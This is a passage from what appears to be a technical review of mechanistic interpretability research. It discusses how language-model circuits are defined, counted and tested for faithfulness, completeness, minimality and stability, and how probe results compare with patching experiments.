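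In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split individual heads into parts using singular value decomposition. This also rewrites a matrix as a sum of pieces that each read along one direction and write along another, but it makes the read directions perpendicular to one another, and the write directions too. They then train a weight between 0 and 1 for each piece, pushing as many weights as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

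On the Mary and John task, only a small share of the pieces in the name-mover heads mattered, and different pieces seemed to have different functions. A name mover is one unit in Wang and colleagues' count of 26 heads, but several units if the pieces are counted. The circuit also uses only part of what the head can do, so in that sense the name mover's share of the circuit is smaller than a whole head. However, Ahmad and colleagues could not interpret every piece, and there is no particular reason to expect the model's functions to lie along perpendicular directions.

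### Moving work into the units

A learned unit can make a circuit smaller by doing computation that was spread across several units. Suppose 30 neurons each respond weakly to French text, and a later head uses the sum of their outputs to choose a French word. Counted in neurons and heads, this circuit has 31 units. A dictionary could replace the neurons with a single "French" feature, which reduces the count to two. The model hasn't changed, but the feature's encoder now does the addition that used to be visible in the circuit.

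In the extreme case, a researcher could define a unit as "whatever the model computes in order to answer Mary". Every circuit for the task would then have one unit, and the count would be uninformative. Actual dictionaries are far more limited, because each feature is a weighted sum followed by a simple threshold. But they can still make a circuit look smaller, to a lesser degree, by including some of its computation within the units. The same is true of Senthil Kumar's edge counts, which treat a whole MLP as one component.

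The number of features in a circuit also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may replace one "red" feature with separate features for red cars, red flags and red hair. A circuit for a varied set of prompts would then need all three, though a circuit for a single prompt might still need only one.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also objects that transcoders describe a layer with functions of a different form from the layer's own, which makes it hard to relate their features to the weights that do the computing. The subcomponents in the paper's own method have to add up to the model's actual weights, which limits how much a subcomponent can do that the model does not.

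Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well transcoder features reflect the layer's own computation. They compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small input changes, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The full transcoder and its neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. The test covers only small changes, but it suggests that many of the features that merge neurons do not correspond to anything the layer computes.

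### When merging is the right description

The best argument for counting merged units is that some of them may be closer to the model's own concepts than neurons are. In an example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were active when the model translated the Russian word for "red", and each of them also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. If the later layers use the combination and ignore what each neuron does separately, counting one red feature is more accurate than counting three neurons.

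Arora and colleagues also had to group neurons before they could explain a circuit. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". One could give the size of this circuit as 257 neurons, 23 neurons or six groups.

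Experiments can partly test whether a group should count as one unit. Arora and colleagues scaled the activity of each whole group up or down and checked whether the model's answer changed as expected from the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Five of the six groups passed this test, but scaling the "state" group did not change the model's top answer.

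## Is the circuit found the smallest one, and the only one?

Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced subject-verb agreement on its own, and the model lost the behaviour without it. A circuit can work on its own, yet the model can keep the behaviour without it if it has another way to do the task. Even a circuit that passes both tests may be larger than necessary, and another search might find a different one that works just as well.

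### Sufficient but not complete

A faithful circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and a complete one also contains every part of the model that can produce it. The usual test of completeness is to ablate only the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is left. If accuracy falls from 90% to chance, the rest of the model can't do the task alone. If it falls only to 80%, the circuit is missing something that can do the task.

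Wang and colleagues' original definition is stricter. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the components in X are intact. A circuit C in a model M is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every subset K of the circuit, where C \ K means C without K. So damaging any part of the circuit should have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. Suppose head B₁ does a job and head B₂ takes over when B₁ is missing. A circuit with B₁ but not B₂ is incomplete, because removing B₁ ruins the circuit but not the model.

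In a critique written during a 2023–24 AI safety research programme, Niels and Iván point out that this definition mixes completeness with faithfulness. If K is empty, the formula compares the circuit's score with the model's, so an unfaithful circuit can never be complete. In their example, component A does the task alone, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit {A, +1} counts as incomplete because it gives wrong outputs, but removing the +1 component makes it complete.

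### Four strengths of minimality

"Minimal" has at least four meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines them for any pass-or-fail test of a circuit. Suppose four edges add +3, +2, +1 and −3 to an output, and a fifth adds 0. With all five edges, the output is 3, and a circuit passes if its output is also 3.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example of a circuit that meets it but not the next one |
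|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | All five edges |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes the circuit fail | +3, +2, +1, −3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts makes the circuit fail | +2, +1 |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit in the model has fewer parts | (+3 alone meets this) |

The four-edge circuit is not the smallest, because cutting +2, +1 and −3 together leaves only the +3 edge, and the output is still 3. Cutting one edge at a time does not reveal this, because each cut changes the output, to 0, 1, 2 or 6. Testing groups of edges does not guarantee the smallest circuit either. In the circuit of +2 and +1, removing any edge or group of edges changes the output, yet this circuit is twice the size of the smallest one.

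Wang and colleagues also test minimality one component at a time. For each component v, they look for a set K such that removing v has a large effect once K is removed. This lets a circuit include backups, since removing a backup B₂ matters once B₁ is gone. But in Niels and Iván's example, {A, +1, −1} counts as faithful, complete and minimal even though A alone does too. If we treat +1 and −1 as a single component, the circuit is no longer minimal, because removing that component changes nothing.

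Stronger guarantees of minimality take more tests. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit among GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges in about 15 tests. A single pass that tries to cut each edge once, as ACDC does, takes 32,491 tests, but an edge kept early may become removable after later cuts. Repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed ensures local minimality, but takes about 528 million tests in the worst case. Testing every subset is practical only for very small circuits, such as those with 13 edges in Senthil Kumar's work.

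One pass would guarantee a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a passing circuit never made it fail. Suppose the finished circuit contained a smaller passing circuit without some edge e. When the search tested e, the other remaining edges included that smaller circuit, so the model would have passed without e and the search would have cut e. Transformers don't generally meet this condition. In the example, +3 passes alone but fails once we add −3, and the negative name movers in the Mary and John task also push against the right answer.

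### What a proof covers

Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, under which adding components to a circuit that passes can't make it fail. The circuit's output must stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous region around a few chosen images, and for all values of the components outside the circuit that inputs from a region at least as large could produce. Those values include the ones the components take in the full model, so the output stays close when a component is restored.

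The proof also assumes that if we take some activations from one input and the rest from another, a single input could produce the mixture. This is a strong assumption. For example, if two neurons copy the same number from the input, their activations are always equal, so no input can produce a mixture in which they differ.

The same framework gives a lower limit on circuit size. A blocking set is a group of parts such that removing them all makes the model fail the test, so every passing circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If {a}, {b, c} and {b, d} are blocking sets, a passing circuit needs at least two parts. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits. In some runs, the circuit found in a single pass matched the lower limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would meet the test.

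The networks in these experiments are image models, not language models, and have between 8 and 72 components each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the usual method, which tests circuits on sample inputs, produced circuits averaging 16 of the 72 filters. Only 46.5% of these circuits stayed within the allowed error throughout the region around their images. The certified circuits averaged 19 filters and all stayed within the allowed error, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. Each certificate also covers only the surroundings of three images from one class, far less than a whole task.

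### Redundant routes

Cutting edges one at a time can also miss parts that matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Suppose two edges into a component each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and x is their sum. The component acts as an AND gate if it outputs the larger of x − 1 and 0, as an OR gate if it outputs the smaller of x and 1, and as an ADDER gate if it outputs x.

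| Gate | Output with both edges, one, or neither | Loss from cutting one edge | Gain from restoring one edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR gate, cutting either edge alone has no effect, but cutting both removes the entire effect. Chen and colleagues found that attribution from gradients at the clean prompt misses both edges. ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep one edge, which depends on the testing order in ACDC and on the starting values of its gates in Edge Pruning.

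The smallest faithful circuit therefore differs from the smallest complete one. If each gate feeds the output directly, a faithful circuit needs both edges into each AND gate but only one edge into each OR gate. A complete circuit needs both edges into each OR gate, since the behaviour survives if either remains, but only one edge into each AND gate. Both circuits need all the additive edges.

Chen and colleagues find the missing edges by running each search in both directions, cutting edges in a clean run and restoring them in a corrupted one. They classify edges that only the cutting search finds as AND, those that only the restoring search finds as OR, and those that both find as additive. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, additive edges are misclassified, so they make the two circuits the same size.

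In the Mary and John task, the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. For example, the induction heads needed both the duplicate-token and the previous-token heads.

Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, ablating circuits from the two-way search did more damage than ablating ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so faithfulness alone would have given little reason to prefer the two-way circuits. The two-way circuits also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge Edge Pruning circuits on the Mary and John task, two circuits differed by about 90 fewer edges on average. Part of the usual variation between runs therefore seems to come from an arbitrary choice among interchangeable edges.

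### Self-repair

Both routes in an OR gate are active all the time, whereas in self-repair a later component changes what it does after an earlier one is removed. Wang and colleagues' eight backup name movers were an early example. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this compensation the Hydra effect.

Results from 2026 give some idea of how much components compensate for one another. When Oskin removed a prediction's largest contributors together, the remaining components offset half or slightly more of the expected drop in the logit. Compensation could also explain much of why Vaidvanathan and colleagues' layer 9 head had a far smaller effect when corrupted than when restored. However, the difference could also arise if a later component was already close to its maximum output.

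Whether a circuit should include backup heads, which do nothing unless another head fails, depends on the claim. A description of how the model normally answers can omit them, but the circuit must include them if the claim is that the model would lose the ability without it. Niels and Iván also treat including backups as a choice, with arguments on both sides.

### Small circuits in a sparse transformer

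*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) presents a language model designed to have units that are easy to interpret. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each token. In an automated test of how well a short description predicts when a neuron fires, its neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

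Because these neurons are known units, researchers can also use the model to check dictionary methods. A transcoder trained on one MLP recovered its neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.46 for a sparse autoencoder.

To find circuits, Korznikov and colleagues added neurons until the circuit gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability with all other neurons set to zero. They tested 16 prompts, each with a prediction of at least 80% probability. Fifteen reached the target within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. They then removed each circuit from the full model:

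| Predicted word | Neurons needed to reach 95% | Share of the original probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| "table" | 19 | 1% |
| "door" | 49 | 2% |
| "eat" | 11 | 20% |
| "read" | 10 | 60% |
| "mirror" | 3 | about 90% |

Three neurons are enough to make the model complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but they are hardly necessary, since removing even a 20-neuron circuit for this prompt left 62.5% of the probability. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant pathways. A circuit can also preserve most of the probability well before it is large enough to be complete. For the "door" prompt, a 20-neuron circuit kept 91% of the probability, but removing it still left 71%.

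The median of 12 covers only MLP neurons, and each circuit explains one prediction. The starting pool is also small, because at most 40 neurons can fire at each token across the five layers, or about 440 over an 11-token prompt.

Dense neurons would probably give larger counts. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's associations. These figures measure which neurons are active together, so they don't show how many dense neurons a particular prediction needs.

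### Comparing with random circuits

Ablating almost any large part of a model does some harm, so the effect of ablating a circuit needs a baseline, usually a random set of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues found that removing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability of "eat", while removing the 11-neuron circuit left 20%. But if the random neurons came from all 40,960 in the model, probably none was active on that prompt. A random set drawn from the active neurons would be a stricter baseline.

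*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matches the random set in type as well as number, since a whole MLP block does far more than one head. Its measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model is right 90% of the time, ablating the random set lowers this to 70%, and ablating the circuit instead lowers it to 20%, then necessity is (70 − 20)/90 = 0.56.

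The study covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the Mary and John task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selects the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the units selected on at least half the prompts. With integrated gradients, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's selected units belonged to the task's circuit when the units were heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% did when they were individual neurons.

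On most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLPs did more harm than ablating the random set. The margin over other tasks' circuits was much smaller. Under integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. Under RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific, and ablating one harmed its own task far more than the others.

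The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, largely because they contained the same MLPs. For the same task, the circuits found by integrated gradients and RelP had an index of only 0.23. The choice of attribution method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Selecting a fixed 10% of units may have included general-purpose components that a smaller circuit would leave out.

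Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. As *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* notes, these tests apply to a circuit that has already been chosen, so they do not show whether new data would lead to a different one. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the work by Shi and colleagues as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

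### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to repeat the target. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three sets of prompts per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

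The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were consistently larger. But edges found only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and activations were interchangeable between bands. Separate runs within one band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC was selecting from many circuits that perform the same computation.

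A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. As a check, small transformers were trained to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised pairing after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure found circuits that differed in structure and function. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed accuracy differences below roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. They also could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

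A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. But other changes to the prompt may matter more than word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found systematically different circuits for different sentence templates of the Mary and John task. Franco and colleagues did not test whether each circuit also works on the other templates.

### Running the search again

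*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much circuits change when the data change. It builds 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, then repeats the circuit search on each. Across three tasks and three models, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two 100-edge circuits with this index would share about 72 edges. The index was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

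Drawing prompts with replacement leaves out about 37% of the originals on average and repeats others, which may partly explain why it gave less stable circuits than new data did. Its circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, compared with 30% for new datasets and 15% for paraphrases.

Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. The study compares seven combinations of settings on an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters. On the task of completing a year range, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, but one of those six had 10 edges, another had 28, and they shared only three. The overlaps were also low on the Mary and John task, but those circuits, which had 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are little evidence of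 how many good circuits exist.

Instability can come from noise, which larger datasets reduce, or from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well however much data the researcher has. The study doesn't separate the two causes. It tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two 100-edge circuits would have to share about 89 edges to reach an index of 0.8.

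### Which errors shrink a circuit and which enlarge it

Redundancy makes a computation look more localised than it is. If ten routes can each do the same job, a search for the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one of them. Combining several runs can make the undercount worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs, but if each run picks one of the ten routes at random, each route appears in about 10% of runs and the majority rule drops them all. In their larger models, however, the edges kept this way worked almost as well as the full circuits.

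Weak forms of minimality can leave a circuit larger than necessary. A circuit that is only locally minimal, meaning that no single part can be removed, can still contain groups of parts that can be removed together, such as edges with effects of +2, +1 and −3, which cancel out. Noisy scores add edges that don't matter, and components that every task needs make a circuit larger even though they aren't specific to the task being studied.

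Pooling circuits across prompts can also make a computation look more spread out than it is. If 16 predictions each depend on 12 neurons, with no overlap, the combined circuit has 192 neurons, even though each prediction is highly localised. Keeping only the neurons that most predictions share would leave an empty circuit.

A circuit can include surplus edges and also leave out backup routes, so its size alone doesn't show which error is larger. Ablating the circuit from the full model can reveal missing backup routes, and removing groups of edges from the circuit can reveal surplus edges.

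## What do experiments find when they test the encoding and the computation together?

Researchers usually measure either how a model encodes a feature or which components produce and use it. A few recent studies measured some of both in the same model, so their results show how well one predicts the other.

### A quotient that the model encodes but does not pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on a task with a known formula. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to output the digit at that position in the base-B form of N. For example, 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 the digits of 255 at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. Position 2 is past the end of the number, so the answer there is 00. The formula is

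answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. It suggests a sequence of steps: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer models from different random starting weights, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B left out of training.

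In the test prompts, D comes after N and B, so the model can combine all three at the token for D. Linear probes on the residual stream at this token recovered B^D almost perfectly and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. The final answer was easiest to recover in the last layer, at the positions where the model outputs it. These results fit the idea that the model works through the formula step by step.

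A weighted sum of N, B and D explained only 50% of the quotient's variance, so the probes were not just relying on simple correlations with the inputs. But probes could recover much of the quotient from the same networks before training. At any layer, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score, compared with 98% for B^D. This fits Kutluozen and colleagues' argument that even a random network makes many quantities easy to read off.

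If the output positions use the quotient, the D token is the natural place to get it. Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to this token in selected layers:

| Layers with attention to the D token blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73% |
| 0–2 | 56% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32% |
| 1–9 | 35% |
| 2–9 | 91% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |

Layer 1 matters most. Its attention reads the residual stream after layer 0, but probes recover the quotient best at layer 2. This timing is only weak evidence that the attention doesn't use the quotient, because probes could already recover it well in earlier layers.

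Patching gave a clearer answer. Darade and Thorat computed the D token's key and value vectors on a second prompt, the donor, and used them only where the output positions attended to that token. Everything else came from the original prompt. When the donor differed only in D, making this change in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 68% of the time on average, with a range of 43% to 81% across the three models. They then made the change in every layer, with donors that differed in one input at a time:

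| Input that differs in the donor | Model keeps the original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

For example, digit 1 of 255 in base 16 is 15, and the quotient is about 15.9. If N is 100, the quotient is 6.25 and the answer is 6. If the output positions used the quotient at the D token, patching in the vectors from the N = 100 prompt should change the answer from 15 to 6. In the experiment, patching in vectors from prompts with a different N never changed the answer. The D token encodes the quotient, but the output positions seem to take only D from it.

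This score counts whole answers, so it could miss a small contribution from the quotient, or a larger one if the output positions also got the same quotient from another token. A circuit search found little sign of such a route. Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions, blocking attention between pairs of tokens and keeping the routes that accuracy depended on. The models were still 93.4% accurate with all the other routes blocked. The circuits kept about 20% of the layer-edges, where a layer-edge is the attention from one token to another in one layer. N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes were the same in all three models.

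The model therefore seems to combine the three inputs at the output positions. It might also compute the quotient there, but Darade and Thorat did not analyse that part of the computation. Their search blocked all 12 heads of a layer together and left the MLPs intact, so the 20% measures how much communication between tokens the model needs, not how many components do the arithmetic. They don't claim the circuit is minimal or unique.

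### Counting characters with several heads

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, can tell when to break a line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits, even though its input tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model keeps count.

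A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still work well because some weighted sum of the six coordinates rises fairly steadily with the count.

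The count is a single number, but its encoding takes up six dimensions, or ten features when measured with a learned dictionary. Each feature is active over its own range of values, and two or three are active at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve lets the model tell neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced counts would need either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve in six dimensions can keep the vectors at similar lengths and still separate them. Later heads can also rotate the curve to align it with a similar curve for the line width, and so detect when the two numbers are close.

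Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Removing it at one early layer substantially increased prediction error only when the next token was a line break. The second intervention used a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and an implied limit of 50, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

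Several heads produce the count together. As the count changes, the output of each important head in layer 0 stays close to a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs forms a curve. For example, suppose one head's output grows along direction a over the first 20 characters and then stays fixed, while another's grows along direction b from 20 to 40 characters. The sum moves along a and then turns towards b, although each output stays on a straight line.

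The real heads do something similar. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts to recent tokens, and different heads shift at different distances. For example, one head attends to the line break for about four tokens, and during that time it pushes the count towards 5 to 20 characters. After that, it pushes the count towards about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Each head is therefore most informative about one part of the line.

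One head could count along a straight line. It could start with all its attention on the line break, shift a small fixed share to each new token, and write a vector whose length depends on the token's length. But a head's output is a weighted sum of transformed inputs, so it can add only limited curvature to what those inputs already have. The MLPs contribute relatively little, since the attention outputs affect the count about four times as much. The encoding's curvature therefore helps explain why the model needs several heads to produce it.

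The outputs of five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and the outputs of 11 heads in the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97. A later step, which estimates how many characters remain on the line, also uses several heads. One of these heads gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but the summed outputs of three heads distinguish the two cases.

The evidence for the subspace is stronger than the evidence for the number of heads. Gurnee and colleagues ablated subspaces, not individual heads, and an R² of 0.93 does not show that the model would break lines correctly with only those five heads. They also tested the heads by inserting the characters "@@", which can mark a new place to start counting from in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, some of the counting heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted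 the model's prediction of a line break. Across 180 two-character insertions, those that diverted the heads' attention more tended to change the prediction more. This supports a role for the heads, but an insertion can also affect other parts of the model.

### The same encoding with two different routes

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares two almost identical tasks. In both, the model follows a series of moves between eight states, each made up of a position on a two-by-two grid and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves occur, while the hidden bit also depends on their order.

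The tasks differ only in how moves change the hidden bit. The rules come from two groups with eight elements, the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8. Making a certain move twice restores the starting state in D8, but in Q8 it restores the position and flips the hidden bit, so the move must be made four times to restore the starting state.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each task, training it to write out the state after every move. They edited the residual stream in layer 12 at the token that gives the current hidden bit. The edit changed the bit's internal value but not the written token. If later layers use the internal value, the model should apply the next move to the edited state.

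They call their measure counterfactual update selectivity, or CUS. It covers only cases in which the edited and original states lead to different next bits:

CUS = P(next bit is right for the edited state) − P(next bit is right for the original state)

A score of 1 means the model always follows the edit, and −1 means it always ignores the edit. In Q8, the model followed the edit about 80% of the time and the original state about 20% of the time, so CUS was about 0.6. In D8, CUS was about 0.8. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the predicted bit usually changed as the rules required. The edit therefore changed the state that the model computed from, rather than just pushing the model towards one answer.

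The encoding was compact in both tasks. Out of 3,584 dimensions, the edit needed only one to reach its full effect in Q8 and two in D8. D8 may also need only one. Editing the direction with the most variance alone had the wrong effect, but another single direction in the two-dimensional space could be enough.

To find the route from the edited token to the next bit, Shih and colleagues disabled 38 candidates one at a time. These were attention edges from one token to another in a given layer, and groups of the weights that fine-tuning had added. For each candidate they calculated

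relative reduction = (CUS before − CUS after) / CUS before

In Q8, one edge in layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the position that predicts the next one, accounted for nearly all of the effect. Masking it lowered CUS by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, while masking any other candidate lowered it by no more than about 15%. Masking a similar edge from the token for the grid position had almost no effect.

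In D8, the same edge was again the strongest, but masking it lowered CUS only from 0.825 to 0.625, a reduction of 24%. Shih and colleagues selected four edges, fixed that choice, and masked them together on ten sets of test items. The average reduction was 68.7%. On the eight sets that played no part in the selection, the edges had these effects:

| Edge in D8 | CUS removed by masking it alone | Extra CUS removed by masking it after the other three |
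|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 23, from the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| Layer 25, from the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| All four together | 0.532 | – |

Masking the edge in layer 23 has little effect on its own but a large effect once the other edges are masked, as we would expect if it partly replaces the edge in layer 22. The 24% for the strongest edge therefore understates how much the model normally relies on that edge, or at least how much it can. Masking the edge in layer 19 or layer 25 adds so little to the effect of masking the other three that the edges in layers 22 and 23 might account for most of the four-edge effect.

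The 68.7% also depends on the choice of edges. Shih and colleagues compared their four edges with 1,000 random sets of four. The median random set removed 0.055 of CUS, and about 99.6% of the sets removed less than the chosen one. But one random set removed 1.022, more than the whole original effect, so the model went from following the edit to favouring the original state. Masking four edges can therefore remove more than 68.7%, though that set may also have damaged the model's ordinary ability to do the task, so it isn't necessarily a better description of the route.

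The contrast between the tasks is still convincing, because the base model, the edit and the list of candidates were the same. The repeated measurements used new test items, not newly trained models, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the rules of the tasks or from chance differences in training. The experiment also covers only how the model uses the hidden bit, because at the edited token the bit is the token's own identity and the model hardly has to compute it. Shih and colleagues identify edges by layer and token, not by head, so even the single edge in Q8 may involve several heads.

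### Task information at many positions

A model can also encode the same information at many token positions. In in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after several pairs like "cat" and "CAT", it capitalises the next word. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied where Llama 3.2 3B represents the task. Each prompt gave five examples of one of eight tasks.

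Cheng and Zhang's probe computed the average activation for each task and assigned each new activation to the task with the nearest average. At the last token of the last example, it identified the task 100% of the time from layer 4 onwards. They then replaced the activation at this token with the average from prompts for a different task. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of the 28 layers they patched. Setting the activation to zero in layer 14 did not hurt the model's performance.

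Replacing the activations at every token of the examples worked much better. In layer 8, this made the model capitalise a word instead of repeating it on 96% of 50 prompts. Replacing only the tokens of the examples' answers worked 94% of the time, and replacing only their inputs never worked. For three pairs of tasks that transferred well, the researchers also varied how many answer tokens they replaced:

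| Answer tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model switches task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that each position contributes necessary information, but their other results fit redundancy better. Adding noise at the last example token did not reduce accuracy in any layer, and the model was 94% accurate with three examples, compared with 98% with five. A few intact examples are apparently enough for the model to continue with the original task. When the researchers patched one position, all the other examples still carried information about that task. The 0% result therefore shows that one position cannot override the others, not that it lacks usable information. Testing that would require removing the task information from the other examples first.

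Averaging the patch over ten prompts with different words may also have made transfer harder by blurring some of the information. Transfer also depended on the format of the answers. Capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop at the end are nearly the same task, but activations from one did not transfer to the other. Across all 56 pairs of tasks, transfer averaged only 16.7%, and seven pairs reached 50%. But activations for labelling words "positive" or "negative" did transfer to prompts that used "good" and "bad", so the model encodes more than the literal answer tokens.

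Shih and colleagues found a similar failure at the final token of prompts with ten examples. They copied that token's activation from a prompt whose examples had correct answers into one where the same answers were shuffled among the examples. When they did this in every layer from a given layer onwards, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Doing it in that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect. Later layers may attend to the shuffled examples again and undo the change, but Shih and colleagues leave the cause open.

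A steering vector added at the same place had 54% of the full effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between the two prompts. At natural length they had almost no effect, much as Che and Li found for published features set to natural values. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes the task at that one place.

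### What builds a probe direction

In the base-digit study, patching showed that the output did not depend on a quantity that probes could recover. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examined a related question in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by comparing the features that produce a probe direction with those that the model's next token depends on.

Palit and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature found in one layer can help to predict the outputs of MLPs in later layers. An attribution graph usually traces which features contributed to the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues instead traced which features contributed to the probe score, the projection of the residual stream onto the probe direction, and they call this concept-targeted attribution.

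For each prompt, they made one graph for the probe score and one for the next token. Each node in a graph is a feature at one token position. They sorted the nodes into those found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both, then removed each group. The table below shows the results for Gemma. Each cell gives the approximate number of nodes, the change in the probe score, and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

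| Concept and initial score | Only in probe graph | Only in token graph | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 102.5 | 190 nodes; −61.2; 0% | 347 nodes; −0.7; 100% | 166 nodes; −66.0; 38% |
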